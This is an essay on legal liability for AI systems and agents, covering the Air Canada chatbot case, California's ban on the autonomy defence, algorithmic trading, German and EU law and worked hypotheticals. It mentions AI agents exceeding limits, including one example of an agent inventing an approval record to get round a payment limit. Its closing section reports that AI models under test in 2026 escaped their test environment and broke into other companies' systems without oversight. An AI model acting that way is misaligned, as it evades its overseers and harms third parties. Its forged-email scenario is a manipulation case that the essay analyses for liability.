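| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

The law holds owners responsible for both Pomeranians and pit bulls, but regulates pit bulls more closely. People in medieval England largely tolerated foxes but set out to eliminate wolves. The comparison suggests that the authorities should try to shut down a dangerous agent that has no owner, which they could do without making it a legal person. Shutting it down would not compensate anyone it had already harmed, but a general compensation fund like the one the European Parliament suggested in 2017 could be more useful to those victims than the right to sue the agent.

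## Air Canada's chatbot and California's ban on the autonomy defence

If an AI agent has no owner, a person it injures has nobody to sue. Air Canada clearly owned its chatbot, but the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case over a few hundred dollars that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. A year later, California legislators used the case as their main example when they wrote Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which stops defendants from blaming their AI's autonomy.

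### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking a flight, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot suggested that customers could pay the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, required customers to apply before the flight.

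Moffatt also phoned the airline, but the wrong advice came only from the chatbot. According to Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* (2024), there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned claiming afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. Business Law Today reports that a representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares.

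Air Canada replied that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its site. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, noted that the airline had not explained why. He wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called a remarkable submission. The famous phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, and the airline may not have said it.

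Air Canada's actual argument had little to do with autonomy. It went against the usual rule of vicarious liability, because under it the airline would not have been liable even if the employee on the phone had misled Moffatt. Rivers's version would also require the chatbot to be a legal person, since only a legal person can be responsible in law, and the chatbot was not one.

Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He did not have to work out how the chatbot produced its answer or how much autonomy it had.

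That settled whose statement it was, but not whether Air Canada had to pay. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements, listed by the law firm Lerners:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement, made through the chatbot, was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt relied on the statement.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

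The tribunal found all five. On the third, it held that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). In principle, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won, even though the chatbot's words would still have counted as the airline's. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

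Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. When a system can send payments or delete records, it is harder to decide what its owner could have expected.

### How the case reached California

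Maggy Krell, a member of the California State Assembly, proposed AB 316 in 2025. Her main concern was children. In her office's statement on the signing, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, she referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". However, the example in the official analyses that legislators read was Air Canada's chatbot.

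California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators before their final vote, relies on a BBC article in which the airline itself "said" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the tribunal, which wrote that the airline had "in effect" made that claim. The difference matters because neither committee described any other attempt at the defence. The legislature's evidence that companies would blame an AI's autonomy was therefore a Canadian tribunal's unsympathetic summary of an argument about agents and employees.

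The argument also failed. The California Senate Rules Committee admitted there were "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses", repeating a sentence from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the defence theoretical and doubted that it would succeed. In a footnote, its staff quoted a ChatGPT response that a defendant could not escape liability this way.

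Supporters of the bill argued that even if courts would reject the autonomy defence, a statute could settle the point without years of litigation. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's two sponsors, pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to apply the same product liability rules to Amazon's marketplace as to a corner shop.

Juries are another reason for the ban, though the committees did not mention them. In the experiment by Furlough and colleagues, people blamed a robot more when they read that it was autonomous. The jurors in *Benavides* had to divide responsibility by percentages. A company's lawyer could lose the legal argument that an AI system is responsible and still persuade jurors to give the company a smaller share. A rule that bars the argument is more useful here than a judge's instruction to ignore it.

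Both conceptions of autonomy appear in the bill's history. The sponsors objected to companies that blame "the intended autonomy of their own machine", which is the design view. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis by describing the ability to learn and act autonomously as the hallmark of AI, which is closer to the property view. The committee also expected that some AI tools would eventually take actions that were not "traceable to a human design choice". The legislature did not have to choose between the two views, because the ban applies whether or not anyone planned the system's autonomy.

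### The three subsections

The result is section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence in wording close to the OECD's. Subsection (b) contains the ban, which applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It "shall not be a defense" that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and the defendant may not assert that it did.

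The three verbs cover everyone from the developer of the underlying model to the business that deploys it. The law firm Baker Botts points out that this includes a deployer that knows little about how the model works. Such a deployer cannot argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously, so its best protection may be a contract that requires the supplier to cover its losses.

Subsection (b) does not define "autonomously". Read broadly, it could stop a defendant from mentioning that no human approved the action. That would be absurd, because the plaintiff will often want to prove the same fact. The California Senate Judiciary Committee understood the bill more narrowly, as preventing defendants from claiming that the AI caused the harm on its own. On this reading, a company may tell the court that its agent worked unsupervised, but may not argue that this excuses the company.

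Subsection (c) states what the ban leaves alone. A defendant may still present:

- any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability"
- other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The drafting is slightly odd, because causation and foreseeability are usually part of what the plaintiff has to prove. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything alleged, for example because the plaintiff sued too late. Still, the purpose is clear enough, and a court is unlikely to exclude evidence about causation or foreseeability because of the label.

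The phrase "any other person or entity" in subsection (c) presumably excludes the AI system. If it didn't, a defendant could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the software, and subsection (c) would restore the defence that subsection (b) removes. Giving AI systems legal personality could therefore weaken California's ban, unless legislators amended it at the same time.

### The objections and the September amendments

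Subsection (c) was not in the version the committees considered. TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would remove foreseeability, careful design and user error from the discussion, and so risk imposing strict liability. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the bill "puts the cart before the horse" by deciding what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue.

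In a later, more careful joint objection, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but worried that a court might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee responded in June 2025 that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims, and that defendants could still present evidence in reply.

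That reply was only a committee's opinion, and a judge might have read the bare ban differently. On 2 September the Senate wrote the reply into the bill. Subsection (c) now protects the three subjects the industry groups had listed: causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Both groups were still listed as opponents that day, but the bill passed the Senate by 38 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

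The amendment made the law weaker than some of its supporters had intended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an earlier analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The enacted text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability.

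### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a property manager in Fresno collects rent for the owners of several buildings and uses an AI agent to pay them each month. A developer trained the model, and a software firm adapted it for property managers and connected it to a bank. The agent reads a forged email that appears to come from one of the owners and gives a new account number. It updates its records and sends $40,000 to a fraudster. The owner sues the property manager, the software firm and the developer for negligence.

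None of them may argue that the agent acted autonomously and that they are therefore not liable. They still have plenty to argue about.

| Defendant | What it may still argue | Evidence that would damage its case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ("developed") | It tested the model and warned customers that forged emails could deceive it. It had no duty to protect a stranger from a purely financial loss. | Tests in which the model regularly obeyed forged emails, and which it did not disclose |
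| Software firm ("modified") | Its product asked a person to confirm every new account number, and the manager switched this off. | A default setting that left confirmation off |
| Property manager ("used") | It followed the firm's instructions. The bank ignored obvious signs of fraud, or the owner had let someone into her email account. | Earlier forged emails that it knew about and did nothing to stop |

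Most of these arguments concern who set the agent's level of autonomy and what they knew at the time. The ban therefore pushes the parties towards the questions that matter under the design view. It also makes records valuable, and Baker Botts advises companies to keep test results, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight. A defendant will need these if it has to prove that it was careful.

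The agent's unpredictability can return as an argument about foreseeability. Compare two statements by the property manager:

- "The agent changed the account number by itself, so we are not liable."
- "The agent had made 20,000 payments without once changing an account number unasked, so no reasonable company would have expected it to."

Both statements rely on the same event, but subsection (b) bars the first and subsection (c) allows evidence for the second. The second is about what the manager could have known, which is a normal subject in a negligence case whether the payment came from an AI agent, a clerk or a faulty printer.

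Whether it succeeds depends on how the court describes the harm. Fraudsters were sending forged invoices to human clerks long before AI agents existed, so a payment to the wrong account is easy to foresee. If the agent had invented a record of the owner's approval to get around a payment limit, the manager might have a better case, at least the first time it happened. Widely reported incidents, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI models under test, make it harder for anyone to claim they never expected an agent to exceed its limits.

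A defendant that argues nobody can predict what such agents will do also weakens its own case, because that unpredictability was a reason to require confirmation before one of them moved $40,000. Its best argument is that this particular agent had behaved predictably until that Friday.

If all three companies took reasonable care, the owner's negligence claims fail. She might still recover her rent from the manager under their contract, but someone with no contract would bear the loss. Krell's statement that the bill "ensures that there is a legal entity held to account" is therefore too strong. TechNet's warning about strict liability was also wrong, at least about the final text. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, was more accurate in writing that it did not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

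No court appears to have applied the section yet. A first ruling is most likely to come from a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. Much of the alleged conduct presumably happened before 2026, so the parties may first dispute whether the section applies. Even if it does, OpenAI has little need to claim that ChatGPT acted autonomously, because it can contest causation, which is hard to prove after a suicide.

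### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

California's section rules out one answer to who is responsible but doesn't provide another. Courts sometimes need a more specific answer, especially when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew. The Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs.

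B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program normally placed most of the orders that kept the market active, so the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers could not repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

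That price came from B2C2. Boonen had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a usual rate of about 0.04, because his software needed a price when the market was empty. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can be invalid if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what time.

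Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. Boonen's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so what he knew was the best guide to why it had offered that price. The court asked whether he had programmed the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. The judges would also have counted anything that he, or whoever was running the software, learned before the trades. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault in the market, let the program exploit it and claim to have written the code innocently.

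Boonen had not known. To know, he would have had to foresee what the judges called a "perfect storm", starting with Quoine's failure to update its program. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown and asked it to call urgently, which suggests he had not set a trap. The court also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake, because the buyers were wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the sale. It held Quoine liable for cancelling the trades.

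The court's approach closely fits the design view because it treated the program's output as the result of an earlier human decision. This approach can burden a program's owner, as when Air Canada had to accept its chatbot's mistake, but it can also benefit the owner, since B2C2 could keep the benefit of the bargain its program made.

The approach works less well for an AI agent that negotiates its own prices. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind matters if a party makes its contracts through a non-deterministic system, which may respond differently to the same input. The engineers who trained the model did not choose the price and probably did not know of the buyer. The deployer is a better candidate, because it instructed the agent and could watch the results. If the deployer noticed on Monday that its agent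 was profiting from a market fault and let it continue until Friday, the court's rule about later knowledge would already cover Friday's trades. For a trade made within the first few seconds, there may be no relevant human knowledge.

### The United Nations' model law

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and its rules mostly don't depend on what anyone knew.

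Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree in advance how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Nobody can deny that an action was theirs solely because the outcome was unexpected. Several people could arguably be the user, so in its guide to the model law UNCITRAL suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

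The guide also explains that the text never calls a system "autonomous" because its drafters wanted to avoid implying that such systems have an independent will. They describe them as tools without legal personality. Their concern was that readers might confuse operational autonomy with moral autonomy, as a jury could. UNCITRAL left the word out to give less support to arguments based on it, while California's legislators used it in their statute to forbid such an argument.

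If a shop's AI agent sells a $2,000 laptop for $20, article 7 attributes the offer to the shop, but national law decides whether the shop must deliver. Countries can also adopt article 8, which prevents the buyer from relying on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. Article 8 would probably stop a customer who ordered fifty laptops at that price, but it would not have stopped Moffatt, because a 90-day deadline does not look like an obvious mistake.

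Article 8 is fairer than a rule that makes the user responsible for everything unexpected the system does, but it raises the problem in *Quoine* again. If the buyer is also an AI agent, someone has to decide what the buyer "knew". The drafters considered a rule on this, and one suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment, but they left the matter to judges.

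### Google's summaries in Munich

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, but a German case concerned false statements about third parties. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams and shady business practices. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

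*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual, because the court held Google directly liable. German law had long protected Google from much of the liability for other people's material that its search engine merely finds. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court refused to extend that protection to the summaries because they use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

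The second reason is the most persuasive. If a claim appears on no website, it can only have come from Google's system, and there is no other author to sue. The third reason resembles the argument for a responsibility gap, except that the court used the threat of a gap as a reason to hold the company responsible. This reason would be weak by itself, because the law leaves some losses without a remedy.

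Google argued that users could check the answers themselves, much as Air Canada had pointed to the correct page on its site. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument. Checking would not have helped the publishers anyway, since other people read the summaries. Google also told The Decoder that it designs the summaries to "reflect" information already on the web, which describes its intention but not what happened here.

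According to Security Management (2026), the court also held that the free speech protection given to a person's opinions does not cover the summaries, because an algorithm produces them. Google was therefore responsible for the words as its own but could not defend them as its opinion. These positions can be consistent, since a company can be responsible for what its machine produces, as it would be for a faulty brake, without the output expressing anyone's opinion there. The ruling was not final, and Google said it would appeal.

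In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) connects the ruling with Air Canada's case and proposes the general rule that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and the law should treat them as such. A company that would be liable for a human writer's inaccurate summary should be liable for the same summary by an AI system. Otherwise it could save money and escape liability by replacing the writer with AI. He adds that tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries. At that error rate, Google could hardly call another false statement unforeseeable.

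The argument about incentives is strong, but the comparison with human agents could help defendants, which Schneier does not intend. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee went far outside the job, and a business is not always bound by a contract that its representative had no authority to sign. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether the owners of "rogue AI" would make the same claim about their systems. If the law treats the system as a tool, as UNCITRAL does, the claim makes no sense, because a tool has no authority to exceed. In California, subsection (b) would probably also bar the claim, since it is hard to see how an AI agent could exceed its authority except by acting autonomously.

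## European product liability for systems that learn

A negligence claim like the one in Fresno fails if everyone took reasonable care, but a strict liability claim can still succeed. European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules with ones written partly for software that changes after sale.

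Member states must apply the directive to products that a company first sells or puts into service on or after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules. The original text covered only products sold "after 9 December", so a product first sold on that day would have fallen under neither set of rules. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

The directive addresses the problem of autonomy in terms of what a product can learn and who can still change it, though it does not use the word "autonomy".

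### Software as a product

Article 4 defines products as all movable things and expressly includes software. Under recital 13, this covers AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Providers under the AI Act, which defines AI systems partly by their autonomy, count as manufacturers. So does a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) therefore warns firms that sell AI agents under their own brand that they will be liable for injuries even if they are not at fault.

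The directive does not apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a robot manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable if the software is defective. This partly addresses the problem of models that thousands of strangers have modified and no one is clearly responsible for, because an injured person can claim against the company that sold a product containing the model.

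Information is not a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for a dangerous mistake in an e-book. It is unclear how courts will apply this to chatbots. A chatbot is software and therefore a product, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. But a company could argue that the harm came from the chatbot's answers, which are information.

### Liability for unexpected behaviour

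A manufacturer is liable only if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals' examples include a machine user who fails to concentrate, much like the driver in *Benavides*.

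Courts must also take into account the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. European Union legislators explain in recital 32 that people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable if that behaviour causes harm.

The legislators accepted Matthias's premise that a learning machine may do things its manufacturer could not predict, but rejected the conclusion that nobody is then responsible, at least for compensation. Under recital 32, the manufacturer is liable because it chose to sell a product that could develop the behaviour, even if it did not choose the behaviour itself. This rule avoids the main weakness of the design view.

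The rule is fair to the extent that manufacturers can limit what their products learn, test them and include the cost of accidents in the price. Buyers can do little of this. But the rule could discourage useful features, because a manufacturer might switch off learning that would have made a product safer overall.

A recital is not a rule in itself, though, and unexpected behaviour is not automatically a defect. If a robot unexpectedly learns to vacuum at night and its owner twists an ankle on the way to turn it off, a court could still find the robot as safe as people are entitled to expect.

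### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. For a product that learns, this defence would cover almost any defect that developed as it learned in its owner's home. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

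Under the directive, a manufacturer has "control" if it supplies the software, agrees to someone else supplying it, or can send updates. Matthias and Sparrow had a much more demanding idea of control, which concerned the machine's particular choices. A manufacturer that can update a million robots controls them in the directive's sense, even if it cannot predict what any one of them will do.

A company might try to avoid liability by giving up its ability to send updates, so that it could again argue that the defect arose after the sale. But an injured owner could reply that the robot was already defective when it left the factory, because it could learn dangerous habits that nobody could correct.

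Learning can also extend the period of liability. Claims normally expire ten years after a product's first sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. According to recital 40, continuous learning can amount to a "substantial modification", which makes the product legally new and restarts the ten years. Where safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and increases or changes the danger. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for longer if it failed to anticipate what its product might learn.

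### Proving a defect in a system nobody can explain

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be almost impossible with a neural network, so the directive offers several kinds of help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
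- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume it.

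The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions. According to recital 48, a claimant does not need to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

These rules could help where a negligence claim would fail, as in the Law Commission's example of the household robot that injures a baby. The parents could argue that the robot had obviously malfunctioned, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise.

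### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers still have a defence that seems well suited to unpredictable machines. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is the development risk defence, which Izquierdo Grau describes in *Development risks defence in the digital age* as one of the pillars of product liability law.

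The defence could undo much of recital 32, since a manufacturer will argue that a defect was undiscoverable if nobody could predict the habit the system learned. As with foreseeability in California, the result may depend on how broadly the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would one day pick up a hot pan. But the defect was discoverable if the court describes it as a robot that learns by trial and error with nothing to stop it from handling hot objects, because engineers have long known that such systems find dangerous shortcuts. Recital 32 supports this broader description, because it treats the ability to develop unexpected behaviour as part of the design.

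The manufacturer's ignorance is no defence, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. The relevant date is less clear, because Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product was sold "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, and the two times could be years apart. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a manufacturer that can still update its robots will have to keep up with new research.

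Member states may also restrict the defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany does not allow it for genetic engineering products.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law:

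| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished its new law, which applies from 9 December, according to Hesse (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria consulted the public on a draft until 12 November, but five days before the directive's deadline the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive binds states, not companies, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old law for a while.

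National versions of the directive may also differ more than the EU intended. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding "excessive difficulties" test, which would make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, lists the EU's product liability directive among its successes in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*. Reed Smith warns that courts may order companies to hand over far more evidence than before, including advice from in-house lawyers, which many member states do not protect from disclosure. Januschewsky, a solo software developer, thinks the directive matters more to small developers than the AI Act does, because anyone who sells an app will be liable in the same way as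 a kettle manufacturer. The directive lets small software firms agree with a larger manufacturer that it will not reclaim compensation from them, though an injured person can still sue them.

### A robot that moves hot pans

Suppose Rūta, who lives in Vilnius, buys a home robot in January 2027. It clears the table, washes up and learns which routines save time. Over the year it learns to finish cleaning the kitchen sooner by taking pans off the stove before they cool. In January 2028 it carries a pan of hot oil past Rūta and burns her arm. The manufacturer never saw this behaviour in its tests, but it can still update the robot.

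Rūta would probably win against the manufacturer. People are entitled to expect that a home robot will not carry hot oil past them. The manufacturer cannot argue that the habit developed after the sale, because the software was within its control. If the company is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer. But other people may have contributed to the habit.

| What caused the habit | Who pays Rūta |
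|---|---|
| The robot's own learning, or an update from the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| A defective planning program that the manufacturer bought from a supplier | The manufacturer or the supplier, either of which may have to pay the full amount |
| A planning program that the supplier wrote exactly as the manufacturer instructed, where the instructions caused the defect | The manufacturer |
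| A hacker who used a security flaw in the robot | The manufacturer, with no reduction for the hacker's part |
| Rūta, who praised the robot whenever it cleared a hot pan | The manufacturer, but perhaps less if she was careless |
| Rūta, who neglected to install an update that would have stopped the habit | The manufacturer, but perhaps less or nothing |

If the manufacturer pays for the supplier's mistake, it can usually try to recover the money from the supplier, but Rūta does not have to wait for them to settle that dispute.

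Praising the robot is probably a foreseeable way to use a machine that learns from its owner, so Rūta's praise would not stop the robot from counting as defective. The court may reduce her compensation only if she was at fault. If the oil had burned her young son, her carelessness would probably not reduce his compensation. Article 13 allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible, and a child is not responsible for his mother. National law might let the manufacturer claim a contribution from her.

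The manufacturer has a better defence if Rūta installed a program from another company that removed the robot's temperature limit. A manufacturer does not consent to such a program merely by making it possible to install. Rūta could then sue the program's seller, since the program is a product too. She might still win against the manufacturer if the manufacturer should have expected people to use such programs and did nothing to make the robot safe with them.

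If every liable company is bankrupt, member states may compensate the injured person from a special scheme, much like the fund the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017. The directive does not require them to create one.

### Losses the directive does not cover

Rūta can claim her medical costs, lost wages and ruined clothes, and compensation for pain if Lithuanian law allows it. She cannot claim the price of the robot, or of a laptop that she used only for work. The directive also excludes:

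- purely financial loss, such as money the robot spends on things she did not order
- discrimination and invasions of privacy
- damage to data that she uses for work, even if she also uses it privately
- any loss suffered by a company.

These exclusions matter a great deal for AI agents because they mostly handle money and data. The directive would not have covered Moffatt's airfare, the stolen rent in Fresno, the business records the maintenance agent destroyed or the damage to the publishers' reputations in Munich. It is much better suited to physical injuries like those in Tempe and Key Largo.

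ActuIA cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Article 15 of the directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit their liability under it, but that does not help a customer who has only lost money, because the directive does not make companies liable for purely financial losses.

The directive also gives people little recourse against a deployer, because turning off an agent's approval step does not normally make a company a manufacturer. People who are harmed by that decision, or who suffer any loss on the list, have to rely on contract law or national negligence rules, which the directive leaves in place.

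### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had also planned to make negligence claims easier. In September 2022, alongside its proposal for the new product rules, it proposed a fault-based AI Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, it would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. Courts would also have presumed causation in some cases.

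If a bank had carelessly ignored its AI system's instructions for use and the system had then refused someone a loan, the applicant would still have had to prove that the bank was at fault. But the court could then have presumed that the fault caused the refusal, unless the bank showed otherwise. National law would have determined what counted as fault and whether the applicant could claim for the loss.

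The Commission's reason for the proposal was close to the view that autonomy is a property of the system. In the text that the Council of the EU (2024) later circulated, the Commission described autonomy, along with complexity and opacity, as one of the "specific characteristics of AI". According to Recital 3, published by EU Monitor, an AI system with "autonomous behaviour" may stand between a person's mistake and the damage, which makes the two hard to connect. This is a problem when liability depends on fault. The product directive avoids much of it because the claimant has to connect the damage to a defect in the product, not to a human mistake.

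The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It published the notice of withdrawal on 6 October (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)). Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)).

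Virkkunen's argument is only partly convincing. The proposed directive would have left each country's definition of fault in place, but without a directive, both those definitions and the rules on evidence differ between countries.

Critics called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive a "strategic mistake", while some in the industry hoped it would simplify a patchwork of AI rules (ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone argues that victims lost more than businesses, because the proposal would have helped them with losses the product directive excludes and with defects nobody could have discovered. She also criticises the proposal for its vague thresholds and for seeming to exclude harm from human decisions based on an AI system's recommendation, a gap that automation bias would have made serious.

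Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal of the AI liability proposal in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). The dispute returned in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, where the Commission defended its decision (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply overlooks compensation, because regulators can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the person the company harmed.

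The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The product directive already treats AI and chargers alike for physical injuries. But she also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI, which would change the current rules. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer could try to use this exemption if an unreleased model caused harm during a test.

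## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees did not direct or oversee the break-in and did not know about it for several days. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models. The EU's product liability directive would not help victims like these, because it excludes losses suffered by companies.

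### What happened at OpenAI

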